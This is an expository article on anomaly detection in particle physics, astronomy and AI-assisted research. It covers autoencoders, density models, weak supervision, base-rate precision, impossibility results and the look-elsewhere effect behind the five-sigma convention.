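# Telling valuable novelty from faults and threats in anomaly detection, AI monitoring and AI-driven research

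## What an anomaly alarm can mean

Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to find events that differ markedly from most of the data. Banks use it to catch fraud, engineers to notice failing machinery, and scientists to look for things that no theory has predicted. A program compares new events with a description of ordinary ones and raises an alarm when the difference is large. The alarm does not indicate what caused the difference. A strange telescope reading may come from random noise, a software fault or a kind of exploding star that nobody has seen before, and all three may receive the same anomaly score.

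After an alarm, someone has to decide what to do, and they need evidence beyond the anomaly score to tell the possible causes apart. Particle physicists and astronomers have worked on this problem for a long time. People who oversee AI systems or check research done by AI agents now face it too.

### From background to alarm

*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) gives a toy example in which an instrument measures a quantity whose true value is 100. Random noise shifts each reading by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about 95% of readings fall between 98 and 102. Suppose a reading of 103 arrives. To call it anomalous, someone must first choose a description of ordinary readings (here, a true value of 100 with bell-shaped noise) and a cut-off beyond which a reading counts as odd.

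The background is the description of ordinary events. The anomaly score is a number that is higher when an event looks more unusual, and here it is the distance from 100. The threshold is the cut-off. A lower threshold lets through more real oddities and more noise.

A galaxy image or the record of a particle collision may contain thousands of numbers, so nobody can write down the background by hand, and the detector has to learn it from examples. One common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. As Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, researchers train the network on data in which ordinary events dominate, so it becomes good at rebuilding those and tends to do badly on anything else. The anomaly score is the squared error $\lVert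 z - z' \rVert^2$ between the event $z$ and its rebuilt version $z'$, which is a rough proxy for how improbable the event is under the background.

Whether an object counts as an anomaly depends heavily on what the search treats as normal. In *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)*, Iskandarli, Lintott and colleagues (2026) chose the common types of supernova as "normal" for their search of a live stream of sky alerts. Active galactic nuclei were therefore anomalies by definition, although astronomers have catalogued these bright galaxy centres in great numbers. The team trained one autoencoder on summary statistics, one on small images and one on the change in brightness over time. In 25 days the search produced 87 unusual supernova candidates for follow-up. An object can look odd in an image but have an ordinary brightness curve, and no two of the autoencoders had more than 11 flagged objects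 in common.

An anomaly score is not a probability, even when it looks like one. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) say this explicitly in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*. Their network scored nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, and they used the scores only to rank the images. They then looked at the top 5,000 by eye and searched the literature for what other astronomers already knew about each object.

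### Three alarms

CMS is a large detector at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's proton collider near Geneva. Collision data arrive there 40 million times a second, far too fast to store them all. A first filter, the Level-1 trigger, has 3.8 microseconds for each decision and passes on about 100,000 events a second, discarding the other 99.75%, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Most trigger rules select patterns that physicists specified in advance. Two newer algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, learn from a random sample of collisions and flag whatever differs from it. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that they selected more than four billion collisions during 2024, including almost 740 million that no other trigger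 rule would have kept.

The threshold in such a system reflects a storage budget. For a related design, *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) sets it to pass one background event in 400, which reduces 40 million events a second to the 100,000 that the Level-1 trigger can hand on. An alarm means that a collision is unusual enough to be worth storing. Physicists need a statistical analysis of a large sample to find evidence of a new particle, so the CMS Collaboration does not treat any single flagged collision as such evidence.

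The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs the southern sky, and its software subtracts an older image from each new one. Whatever has brightened, faded or moved remains in the difference, and if it stands out clearly from the noise, the software sends an alert to astronomers. It sent 800,000 alerts on the first night, in February 2026, and the planned maximum is 7 million a night, according to Gizmodo.

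In the third example, AI agents did the searching. Kevin Bond, an OpenAI engineer and amateur astronomer, used the company's programming agent, Codex, to build a planet-hunting program. One AI agent in it scanned the brightness records of about 100,000 stars from the Kepler space telescope for suspicious signals, and a second examined the candidates more closely. *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says the program flagged more than 200 signals, 10 of them from planets that astronomers had already confirmed. Bond sent the results to an astronomer at the SETI Institute, who reran the search and found the same two new candidates, which are still unconfirmed. In one case, the star dims every 13.8 days, as it would if a planet about 2.4 times as wide as the Earth were passing in front of it.

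### Chance, artefacts and real novelty

Take the reading of 103 again. The simplest explanation is that nothing happened. Noise alone pushes a reading to 103 or higher about once in 740 measurements, so anyone who takes a million measurements should expect some 1,350 of them. That "once in 740" is a p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only background is present. In the notation of Amram and colleagues, with $t$ for the quantity under test and $H_0$ for the hypothesis that there is only background,

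$$p = P(t \ge t_{\mathrm{obs}} \mid H_0).$$

Physicists usually convert the p-value into a number of standard deviations (sigma), $Z = \Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Two sigma means a p-value of about 1 in 44, three sigma about 1 in 740 and five sigma about 1 in 3.5 million.

In one CMS search, physicists kept the 1% of collisions with the highest anomaly scores and looked for an excess at any one mass. Such an excess is a collective anomaly, meaning the events are unusual as a group even though each might look ordinary. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the largest excess reached 2.9 sigma. Background alone would produce an excess that large at a given mass about once in 540 tries, and CMS claimed no discovery.

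A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation and leaves the others standing. Someone who knocks the instrument can produce a reading of 110, ten sigma out, and no amount of bell-curve arithmetic will reveal the knock. An unusual result that the instrument, the software or the analysis has produced is an artefact. (The word covers faults in the measuring, whatever the thing measured. For an engineer watching a turbine, a cracked blade is the real event and a loose sensor is the artefact.)

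According to Rubin Observatory's *Alert packets* (2026), each alert starts from a detection of at least 5 sigma in the difference image. A badly aligned subtraction can easily exceed that threshold, so the observatory also gives each detection a reliability score. In *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing*, Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues (2026) describe the score as running from 0 for an artefact to 1 for a real source in the sky. The developer of Lasair's *r0b*, a filter for one of the services that sort and redistribute the alerts, found the score very useful for first cuts but not enough to produce a clean stream.

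Artefacts can outnumber everything else. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD* that 68% of the outliers they analysed in an earlier search were bogus brightness records. A detector can also generate false alarms because its background is out of date. AXOL1TL and CICADA learned from collisions under particular conditions, and the CMS Collaboration warns that their scores can drift when the number of simultaneous collisions or the hardware's response changes, so its physicists have to monitor the algorithms and retrain them from time to time.

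The remaining possibility is that the event is real and the background covers it barely or not at all. Such an event need not be new to science. The Z boson, which physicists discovered in 1983, stands out clearly among the collisions that AXOL1TL selects. It is only rare in the random sample from which the algorithm learned. Causes can also combine, as when a real but faint source crosses the threshold only on a night when noise brightens it.

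### Value and danger

If the follow-up rules out chance and artefacts, we still need to ask both whether the finding has any value and whether it could hurt anyone, since answering one question does not answer the other.

The United States built its Vela satellites to watch for gamma rays from secret nuclear tests in space. In the late 1960s, the satellites recorded gamma-ray flashes that did not come from a bomb. These gamma-ray bursts posed no military danger but had great scientific value, and Pruzhinskaya and colleagues use them as their example of a completely unforeseen discovery.

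Other combinations are possible. An asteroid on course for the Earth is dangerous even if its composition is ordinary. According to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*, Rubin should find millions of asteroids, many of them near the Earth, so the same images will serve both discovery and defence. An AI agent that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has produced something both valuable and dangerous, because the owners can repair the flaw but a thief could exploit it. A harmless asteroid that crosses one frame of a supernova search is real, but it is neither a threat nor useful to the people running the search.

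An asteroid specialist might disagree with that last verdict. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues argue that scientific interest depends on the expert and the task. Their example is a supernova researcher who overlooks a peculiarity in a pulsating star that a specialist in such stars would spot at once. Danger likewise depends on facts that the anomaly score doesn't capture. An asteroid's orbit determines whether it is dangerous, and its brightness and colour may be ordinary.

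### Why most alarms about rare things are false

Three quantities describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of important events it flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary events it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are true, and is the figure that matters to the people who have to respond to them.

A detector can do well on the first two and terribly on the third. Suppose only 10 of 1,000,000 events matter, and a detector catches 90% of those 10 and flags 1% of the rest.

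| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that matter | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary events | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

Nine alarms are true and about 10,000 are false, so precision is about 0.09%, or one true alarm in some 1,100. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add only one true alarm. Precision depends mainly on how rare the target is (the base rate) and how often the detector flags ordinary events (the false positive rate). If 10,000 of the million events mattered, the same detector would give 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. With only 10 that matter, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009% before half its alarms were true.

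In the same example, 99.9% of alarms are false, even though every flagged event has a p-value of 1% or less. People often misread the p-value as the chance that an alarm is false. It is actually the chance that an ordinary event would score at least that high. The person answering the alarm needs to know how likely it is that a high-scoring event is ordinary, and calculating that requires the base rate, which nobody knows in a search for the unknown. Statisticians have methods that limit the expected share of false discoveries, called the false discovery rate, without knowing the base rate.

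Real searches give some idea of precision once people have inspected the candidates. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) describes an earlier search in which astronomers inspected 150 candidates and judged 7 scientifically interesting, just under 5%. Bond's planet search is harder to assess. The 10 known planets among its 200-odd signals show that the program can find planets, but not how many of the other signals are planets. Calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the known planets it missed.

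Further checks can improve a detector's poor precision. If the 10,009 alarms in the example go through a second test that also passes 90% of the events that matter and 1% of the rest, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. A third such test leaves about 7 true alarms and 1 false one, which raises precision to 88%. This calculation assumes that the tests make mistakes independently. If 50 of the false alarms came from one faulty sensor and every test relied on that sensor, all 50 could pass every test. Rerunning a planet search on the same brightness records can expose a mistake in the first run, but any fault in the records will still be there.

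## Rare events and unexpected excesses

The last calculation assumed a detector that catches 90% of the events that matter. Whether anyone can build one depends on what "unusual" means. The word has two meanings, which lead to different anomaly scores.

Write $x$ for everything the instrument records about an event. The background density $p_b(x)$ is high where ordinary events crowd together and low where they are sparse. The signal density $p_s(x)$ describes in the same way the events that the search hopes to find. An outlier is a single event in a sparse part of the background, so the natural score for it is

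$$s_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \frac{1}{p_b(x)}.$$

A collective anomaly, like the excess at one mass that CMS looked for, can occur where the background is dense. Suppose a physicist expects 10,000 collisions in a narrow range of masses and counts 10,500. Chance moves such a count by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so the excess is five sigma. Yet all 10,500 collisions may look perfectly ordinary. To pick out the extra 500 or so, the physicist needs to know how many times likelier each event is under the signal than under the background:

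$$s_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \frac{p_s(x)}{p_b(x)}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that if the probability densities of the signal and the background are both known, no score detects more of the signal at the same false positive rate than the ratio of the signal density to the background density.

Amram (2026), in *ML-based Model Agnostic Searches in Particle Physics*, warns against treating the search for rare events and the search for unexpected excesses as one problem. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, point out that an outlier detector may miss a signal that lies in the bulk of the background, however much signal there is. Conversely, a program that has to learn the ratio from data may learn very little from one bizarre event.

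### Learning what is ordinary

An autoencoder never calculates $p_b(x)$. Its reconstruction error can stand in for $1/p_b(x)$ only because the compressed version of each event is so small. If the compressed version were as large as the original, the network could copy its input and reconstruct anomalies as accurately as other events.

Other models estimate the density itself. A normalising flow learns a reversible function that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of an event is then the height of the bell curve at the corresponding point, multiplied by a factor for how much the function stretches or squeezes the data there. A variational autoencoder both compresses the data and forces the compressed numbers to follow a bell curve, so that researchers can estimate a density from them.

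These models can fail badly. According to *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, a normalizing flow trained on pictures of clothing rates handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. ("Out-of-distribution" data comes from a source other than the training data.) Researchers disagree about why this happens.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) attributes detection failures to treating high density as a sign of normality. In 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but it will almost certainly never appear because sequences with about 750 heads are far more numerous. On this view, a detector should check whether an event's density is close to the usual value, and treat densities that are too high as suspicious, as well as those that are too low.

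Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models instead, and show how small those errors can be. For example, there might be a million possible clothing pictures, all equally probable, and 100 digit pictures that should have probability zero. If a model wrongly moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from clothing to digits, each digit picture gets a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than any clothing picture. The model would still produce a digit only once in 10,000 tries, and its average log-probability on real clothing would change only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. An engineer who checked the model against ordinary data would probably not notice the fault.

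Even a perfect density model would not be enough to determine which points are outliers, though. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) attribute this to the choice of variables used to record the data, because changing the variables can change which points have low density.

### Rare in one variable, common in another

Let $z$ be a particle's speed and $y = z^2$ its energy, in units that remove the constants. Each number determines the other, so a list of speeds and a list of energies hold the same information. Suppose the background energies follow $p_y(y) = e^{-y}$, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. To get the density of speeds, multiply by the rate at which $y$ changes with $z$:

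$$p_z(z) = p_y(z^2)\left|\frac{dy}{dz}\right| = 2z\,e^{-z^2}.$$

This density is zero at $z = 0$, exactly where the density of energies peaks. Three particles show what happens to the ranking.

| Particle | Speed $z$ | Energy $y$ | Density of speeds | Density of energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.858 | 0.613 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

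A search for rare speeds would flag the slow particle first, but a search for rare energies would rank it as the most ordinary of the three. Squaring speeds between 0 and 0.1 gives energies between 0 and 0.01. Both ranges contain the same particles, about 1% of the background, but the energy range is a tenth as wide, so the density there is ten times higher.

The Jacobian, here $|dy/dz| = 2z$, is the factor that converts one density into the other. A change of units multiplies every density by the same constant, so the events keep their ranking, but a nonlinear transformation such as a square or a logarithm can reorder them.

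A change of variables can also remove the ranking. If we replace each speed with the share of background particles that are slower, $u = 1 - e^{-z^2}$, a tenth of the background lies between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. The density is then $p_u(u) = 1$ everywhere, and no particle is rarer than any other. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to data with any number of dimensions. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of variables can give every event whatever density someone chooses. It only has to stretch or squeeze one coordinate by the right amount at each point. Someone could hide an anomaly this way without altering the density model.

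The effect is milder in practice, but not small. Kasieczka and colleagues took simulated collisions and described each by the masses of its two main jets (narrow sprays of particles). They used a normalising flow to select the rarest 1% of background events. They then replaced each mass by its logarithm, a routine step for quantities that span a wide range, and repeated the selection. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events. Every analysis involves such a choice of variables, whether they are brightness curves, jet masses or the internal activations of an AI model.

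Zhang and colleagues object that a density of zero stays zero under any such change of variables. If digits never occur among clothing pictures, a perfect model will reject them in every set of variables. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest bell-curve noise in the pixels gives every possible picture some positive density. Zhang and colleagues accept that data cannot show whether the true density is zero or just tiny. For physical instruments, Le Lan and Dinh seem to have the stronger argument, because detector noise can in principle produce almost any reading. A search can therefore rarely count on a region where the background is strictly impossible.

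### Why simple anomalies escape

Most jets at the Large Hadron Collider come from ordinary quarks and gluons. Physicists call these QCD jets, after the theory of the strong force, and they usually have a single core. A top quark decays almost at once, and at high energy its decay products typically form one jet with three cores.

An autoencoder trained only on QCD jets gives high scores to top jets, as physicists would hope. But Amram and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained only on top jets is poor at picking out QCD jets. If the score measured only unfamiliarity, both experiments should succeed, since neither network was trained on the other kind of jet. The score is the network's reconstruction error, which also depends on how hard an event is to compress, and a network that can reconstruct three clusters of energy can easily reconstruct one. Physicists call this complexity bias.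 A search may therefore miss a new particle because its traces are simpler than the background.

Density models have a similar bias. In a picture of one solid colour, the first pixel is enough to predict the rest, but in a picture of random noise, no pixel helps predict another. House numbers and handwritten digits are smoother than photographs of animals or clothing, which may help explain the strange ratings above. Flows also tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and much of what they learn applies to any picture.

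In *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, Fraser, Homiller and colleagues found that modelling the background better does not reliably solve these problems. They trained variational autoencoders with different settings on QCD jets, then tested them on jets from top quarks and from W bosons. The best settings for one signal were often not the best for the other, and the settings that described the background best were not necessarily good for finding either signal.

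Zhang and colleagues produced an even odder case, in which a flawed model detected anomalies slightly better than the true density did. They used the output of an existing image model as the ordinary data, so they knew the true density exactly. A second model learned that density imperfectly from 40,000 samples. Pictures of celebrities' faces looked more anomalous than ordinary pictures 96% of the time under the true density and 98% of the time under the second model, whose errors happened to be larger on faces.

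Normalised autoencoders, which are penalised during training for reconstructing unfamiliar events too well, reduce the bias. But checking whether any such adjustment has worked requires testing it on example signals, and those examples introduce assumptions about what the search will find.

### Learning the ratio from two mixtures

The ratio $p_s/p_b$ does not depend on the variables. A change from speed to energy multiplies both densities by the same factor, which then cancels:

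$$\frac{p_s(y)}{p_b(y)} = \frac{p_s(z)\,|dz/dy|}{p_b(z)\,|dz/dy|} = \frac{p_s(z)}{p_b(z)}.$$

For the slow particle in the table, that factor is 50, on top and on the bottom alike.

The outlier score is a special case of the ratio, because $p_s/p_b$ ranks events the same way as $1/p_b$ when $p_s$ is constant. Le Lan and Dinh credit this interpretation to the computer scientist Christopher Bishop. Someone who looks for rare speeds therefore assumes, in effect, that new particles are equally likely to have any speed, and someone who looks for rare energies assumes the same about energy. These assumptions contradict each other, and writing down the ratio at least makes explicit which one is being made.

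A search for an unknown signal has no $p_s$ to use as the numerator of the likelihood ratio. In 2017, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler found a way around this, which they named Classification Without Labels (CWoLa). It is a form of weak supervision in which a classifier learns from mixed samples without labels showing which individual events are signal.

Take two samples, $M_1$ and $M_2$, with signal fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$, where $f_1$ is larger. Nobody has to know either fraction. If the background events in both samples follow the same density $p_b$, then

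$$p_{M_1} = f_1 p_s + (1-f_1)\,p_b, \qquad p_{M_2} = f_2 p_s + (1-f_2)\,p_b.$$

Divide one by the other, and write $r$ for the ratio $p_s/p_b$ that the search wants:

$$\frac{p_{M_1}}{p_{M_2}} = \frac{f_1 r + (1-f_1)}{f_2 r + (1-f_2)}.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $r$ is $(f_1-f_2)/(f_2 r + 1 - f_2)^2$, which is positive whenever $f_1 > f_2$. The mixture ratio therefore rises with $r$, and sorting events by either one gives the same order. With $f_1 = 10\%$ and $f_2 = 2\%$, for example, the mixture ratio is 0.92 for an event that the signal never produces, 1 for an event equally likely under signal and background, and 3.66 for an event 100 times likelier under the signal.

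A classifier can learn the mixture ratio because the sample each event came from is known. A neural network can be trained to predict the sample, using equal numbers of events from each. Its best possible output is $h = p_{M_1}/(p_{M_1}+p_{M_2})$, so $h/(1-h)$ equals the mixture ratio. The network has then learned to rank signal above background without any events labelled as signal or background.

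Kasieczka and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which background and signal formed two overlapping bell-shaped clouds. An autoencoder and a normalising flow both found the signal reasonably well in the original variables. Both failed when the researchers replaced each variable with its percentile in the background. A different transformation made them systematically discard signal. A CWoLa classifier, trained on one sample with 10% signal and another of pure background, performed equally well whichever variables were used.

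### A 2% mismatch

CWoLa relies on the two backgrounds being the same, and a small signal makes that condition very strict. Suppose 1% of $M_1$ is signal and $M_2$ is pure background. The mixture ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_{M_1}}{p_{M_2}} = 0.01\,r + 0.99.$$

An event that is equally likely under signal and background ($r = 1$) has a ratio of 1. An event three times as likely under the signal ($r = 3$) has a ratio of $0.01 \times 3 + 0.99 = 1.02$, so the classifier has to detect a 2% difference to tell the two apart.

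Now suppose that in some region the background of $M_1$ is 2% denser than the background of $M_2$, perhaps because the instrument behaved slightly differently. An event there with $r = 1$ has a ratio of $0.01 + 0.99 \times 1.02 \approx 1.02$. Without the mismatch, an event three times as likely under the signal as under the background would have about the same ratio, so the classifier cannot tell the two apart. If only 0.1% of $M_1$ were signal, the same mismatch would raise the ratio about as much as an event 21 times as likely under the signal.

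The method still works well for signals that cluster tightly. At a signal fraction of 1%, an event 1,000 times more likely under the signal than under the background has a mixture ratio of about 11, so a 2% mismatch hardly matters. But a mismatch can affect a large share of the events, while the signal affects very few, so Amram and colleagues warn that any difference between the backgrounds will typically dominate the training. Much of the work in a collider search goes into building a background sample that matches closely enough.

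CWoLa also needs enough signal to learn from. If the data contain none, the classifier can learn only random differences between two samples of background, and it will be poor at recognising a signal that appears later. An outlier detector performs about the same whether the signal is plentiful or almost absent, which is one reason to use both methods.

### Why no detector finds everything

CWoLa assumes that the signal is more concentrated in one sample than in the other, and outlier detection assumes that the signal lies where the background is sparse. Several mathematical results, each from different premises, rule out a detector that assumes nothing and catches every kind of anomaly.

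Zhang and colleagues consider a detector that judges events one at a time. Their argument uses four premises:

1. The detector turns each event into a single score, and raises an alarm according to the score alone. It may know the background perfectly.
2. Different events can share the same score.
3. The anomalies may follow any distribution other than the background.
4. A useful detector must flag anomalies more often than it flags ordinary events.

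Given the first two premises, one can change the relative frequency of background events that share a score while keeping every score exactly as common as before. The third premise allows the resulting distribution as a source of anomalies. Whatever its threshold, the detector flags the same share of events from this distribution as from the background. Its power equals its false positive rate, so it does no better than guessing and fails the fourth premise.

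Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the background is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points whose density depends only on distance from the centre. If every point moves onto one diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, a density-based detector gives exactly the same scores as it would for the background, although anyone who plotted the points would notice the line immediately.

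Since a plot shows many events at once, one could test whole samples instead. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that such tests have limits too. He let the data depart from the background in infinitely many independent directions, as when a density has one extra ripple, or two, or three. For a given false positive rate, any test then has almost flat power except in a finite number of these directions, which depend on the test. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) states the result for departures so small that the sample can barely reveal them.

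A simple test shows why. It measures the departure from background in each of $k$ independent directions, in sigmas, and adds up the squares. With background alone, the total averages $k$ and varies by about $\sqrt{2k}$. A real three-sigma departure in one direction adds 9, which stands out if the test covers 2 directions and the total usually varies by 2, but not if it covers 200 and the total varies by 20. Giving some directions more weight makes the test more sensitive there and less sensitive elsewhere. More data would make any one departure easier to detect, and with enough data some tests detect every fixed difference in a single variable. But a search for new physics usually looks for effects that its data can barely reveal, because earlier searches would probably have found anything large.

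The third result comes from *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), in which Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a program trained only on ordinary examples can learn to recognise everything else. They call the task learnable if, with enough examples, the program's error approaches the lowest its family of models could achieve, whatever the anomalies are.

The trouble is that noise and signal overlap, so a reading of 103 could be either. The best rule classifies it as ordinary if signals are scarce and as anomalous if they are common. Examples of ordinary readings don't show how common signals are, so the program can't choose between the rules. Fang and colleagues prove that if anomalies may follow any distribution, the task is unlearnable for every family of models except trivial ones. Even without overlap, a family of limited flexibility can still fail when there are infinitely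 many possible inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves impossibility theorems in a version of the theory that fits the performance measures researchers commonly use.

All three arguments assume that anomalies can take practically any form, and physicists reject that assumption. They do not expect physical processes to rearrange events in ways that preserve a detector's scores. A new heavy particle that decays into two jets should produce an excess of events near one mass, because the jets carry away its energy and momentum. A test that looks only for such excesses is less able to detect many other departures, but no physical process would cause most of them. Amram and colleagues recommend building in assumptions of this kind to make searches more sensitive to real effects and less sensitive to noise and instrument faults. Restricting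 the form of anomalies can also help in learning theory. Fang and colleagues show that if anomalies keep a minimum distance from all ordinary data, and further conditions hold, a program can learn to detect them by measuring how far each event lies from its nearest training examples.

Assumptions restore statistical power only where they hold. In one CMS search for pairs of unusual jets, physicists tried several anomaly detectors on about 20 kinds of simulated signal. Amram and colleagues report that, for some signals, the detectors raised the statistical significance up to sixfold compared with a search that didn't select events by anomaly score. For several others, no detector helped. The theorems do not rule out one method detecting an anomaly that another misses. Amram and colleagues found that the scores of five detection methods were only weakly correlated, which suggests that the methods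 were sensitive to different things.

In their reply, the physicists also assume that nobody is choosing the anomalies. Someone who knows how a detector calculates its scores can look for the rearrangements that nature is unlikely to produce.

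## How chance produces false discoveries, and how to limit them

Noise would produce an excess at least as large as the 2.9 sigma one at CMS about once in 540 tries, but only if the mass were chosen in advance. The physicists had searched a range of masses and reported the largest excess they found. The more places people search, the more likely noise is to produce something striking in one of them.

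### Local and global p-values

The local p-value is the probability that, at one place chosen beforehand, background alone produces an excess at least as large as the one observed. The global p-value is the probability that it does so anywhere in the search. Physicists call the difference between the two the look-elsewhere effect.

Suppose a physicist divides a range of masses into 100 separate windows, so that chance acts independently in each, and finds a 3 sigma excess in one of them. The local p-value is 0.00135. A given window therefore stays below 3 sigma with probability 0.99865, and the global p-value is the probability that at least one of the 100 does not:

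$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{local}})^{N} = 1 - 0.99865^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

About one such search in eight would turn up a 3 sigma excess even with no real signal. The global significance is therefore 1.1 sigma, and the excess would need to be 4.2 sigma locally to reach 3 sigma globally. Physicists call the ratio of the global to the local p-value the trial factor, which here is about 94. A simpler rule, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the local p-value by the number of windows, which gives a global p-value of 0.135. This estimate is never too low, even if the windows overlap.

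The Bonferroni trial factor can be far too high, though, because in practice physicists slide a template of the expected bump along the mass axis in small steps, and neighbouring positions share most of their events. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) simulated a scan of 350 positions across a range 50 times as wide as the template. Bonferroni would give a trial factor of 350, but the true factor was about 50 for an excess of about 3.2 sigma. A wider template lowers the true factor because fewer distinct positions fit in the range.

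Simulating the global p-value directly takes about ten million artificial data sets if the excess is near 5 sigma. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells published a cheaper method in 2010. Let $q$ be the square of the local significance at each mass, or zero where there is a deficit. In data without a signal, $q$ rises and falls along the range. The physicist counts how often it rises through some low level $c_0$, averages the count over about 100 simulated data sets, and calls the average $N(c_0)$. Theory gives the rate at which such crossings become rarer at higher levels, so for an observed peak of height $c$,

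$$p_{\text{global}} \approx p_{\text{local}} + N(c_0)\,e^{-(c-c_0)/2}.$$

In the simulated scan, $q$ rose through 0.5 about 4.6 times on average. A peak of $c = 10$, or 3.2 sigma, has a local p-value of 0.0008, and the formula gives a global p-value of $0.0008 + 4.6\,e^{-4.75} \approx 0.04$.

A strong result can remain significant after the correction. When ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the Large Hadron Collider, found the Higgs boson in 2012, its excess had a local significance of 5.9 sigma. The search covered masses from 110 to 600 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the usual unit for particle masses; a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). Correcting for that range lowered the significance to 5.1 sigma, a trial factor of about 100.

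How far "elsewhere" extends is partly a matter of judgement. It could cover only the masses examined in one analysis, or every analysis in a laboratory. One search at the Tevatron, an earlier collider near Chicago, scanned 5,036 distributions of mass. An excess of 3 sigma would be notable in one distribution chosen beforehand, but if the 5,036 were independent, about seven should exceed 3 sigma at any given point by chance. Grosso and colleagues do not think there is one correct scope, and ask physicists to state which one they used.

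### Why physicists ask for five sigma

In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and many of the bumps they announced disappeared later. Nobody could calculate a trial factor for a single result, but in a 1968 survey Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field as a whole was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone should produce about 135 excesses of 3 sigma and three of 4 sigma every year, but one of 5 sigma only every 35 years. He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma.

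Rosenfeld also worried about choices that people made after seeing the data. He wrote that a fluctuation of 2 or 3 sigma could grow to 4 or 5, and that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". A program called GAME tested this by hiding an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first person to use it picked out two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

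The threshold also leaves a margin for errors in the instrument and the analysis, and it reflects the harm a mistake can do. A false discovery can send a whole field after a particle that does not exist, as nearly happened in 2015. That December, ATLAS and CMS both announced more photon pairs than expected at a combined mass near 750 GeV, where no known particle lies. In ATLAS's published analysis, the excess was 3.9 sigma locally, about 1 chance in 21,000. Grosso and colleagues note that ATLAS calculated the global significance over every mass and width in the search. It was 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56.

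CMS had a weaker excess at about the same mass, initially 2.6 sigma locally and 1.2 globally. That coincidence was a better reason for excitement than either global figure, because the excess in one detector's data effectively gave physicists a specific mass to check in the other's. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the particle could be. Neither collaboration had claimed a discovery, and in August 2016 both reported that the excess was absent from much larger samples of new collisions.

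Critics of the convention mostly object to using one number for everything. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), Louis Lyons argued that the threshold should depend on how surprising the claim is, how important it would be, how many places the physicists searched and how much error the instrument could introduce. He suggested 3 sigma for some processes that established theory predicts, and more than 8 for a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light.

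Lyons and his co-authors also objected in their 2026 review that physicists still apply the 5 sigma rule to local significance, which makes it stricter for a narrow search than for a broad one. With a trial factor of several hundred, 5 sigma locally can mean less than 4 globally. They propose requiring 5 sigma globally for a new particle and 3.5 for a process that theory already predicts. This seems better than the present rule, because the safety margin would then cover only what nobody can calculate, such as the effect of all the searches that other people are running. It would not have changed the outcome for the 750 GeV excess, which was below 5 sigma both locally and globally.

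### Trials that nobody counts

A trial factor is easy to work out when the search is a list of windows, but machine learning can hide how many tests were run. Amram and colleagues point out that each choice of network design, training data or settings defines a separate test. If an analyst tries twenty versions of a classifier and publishes the one with the largest excess, the look-elsewhere effect applies to all twenty, but readers see only one.

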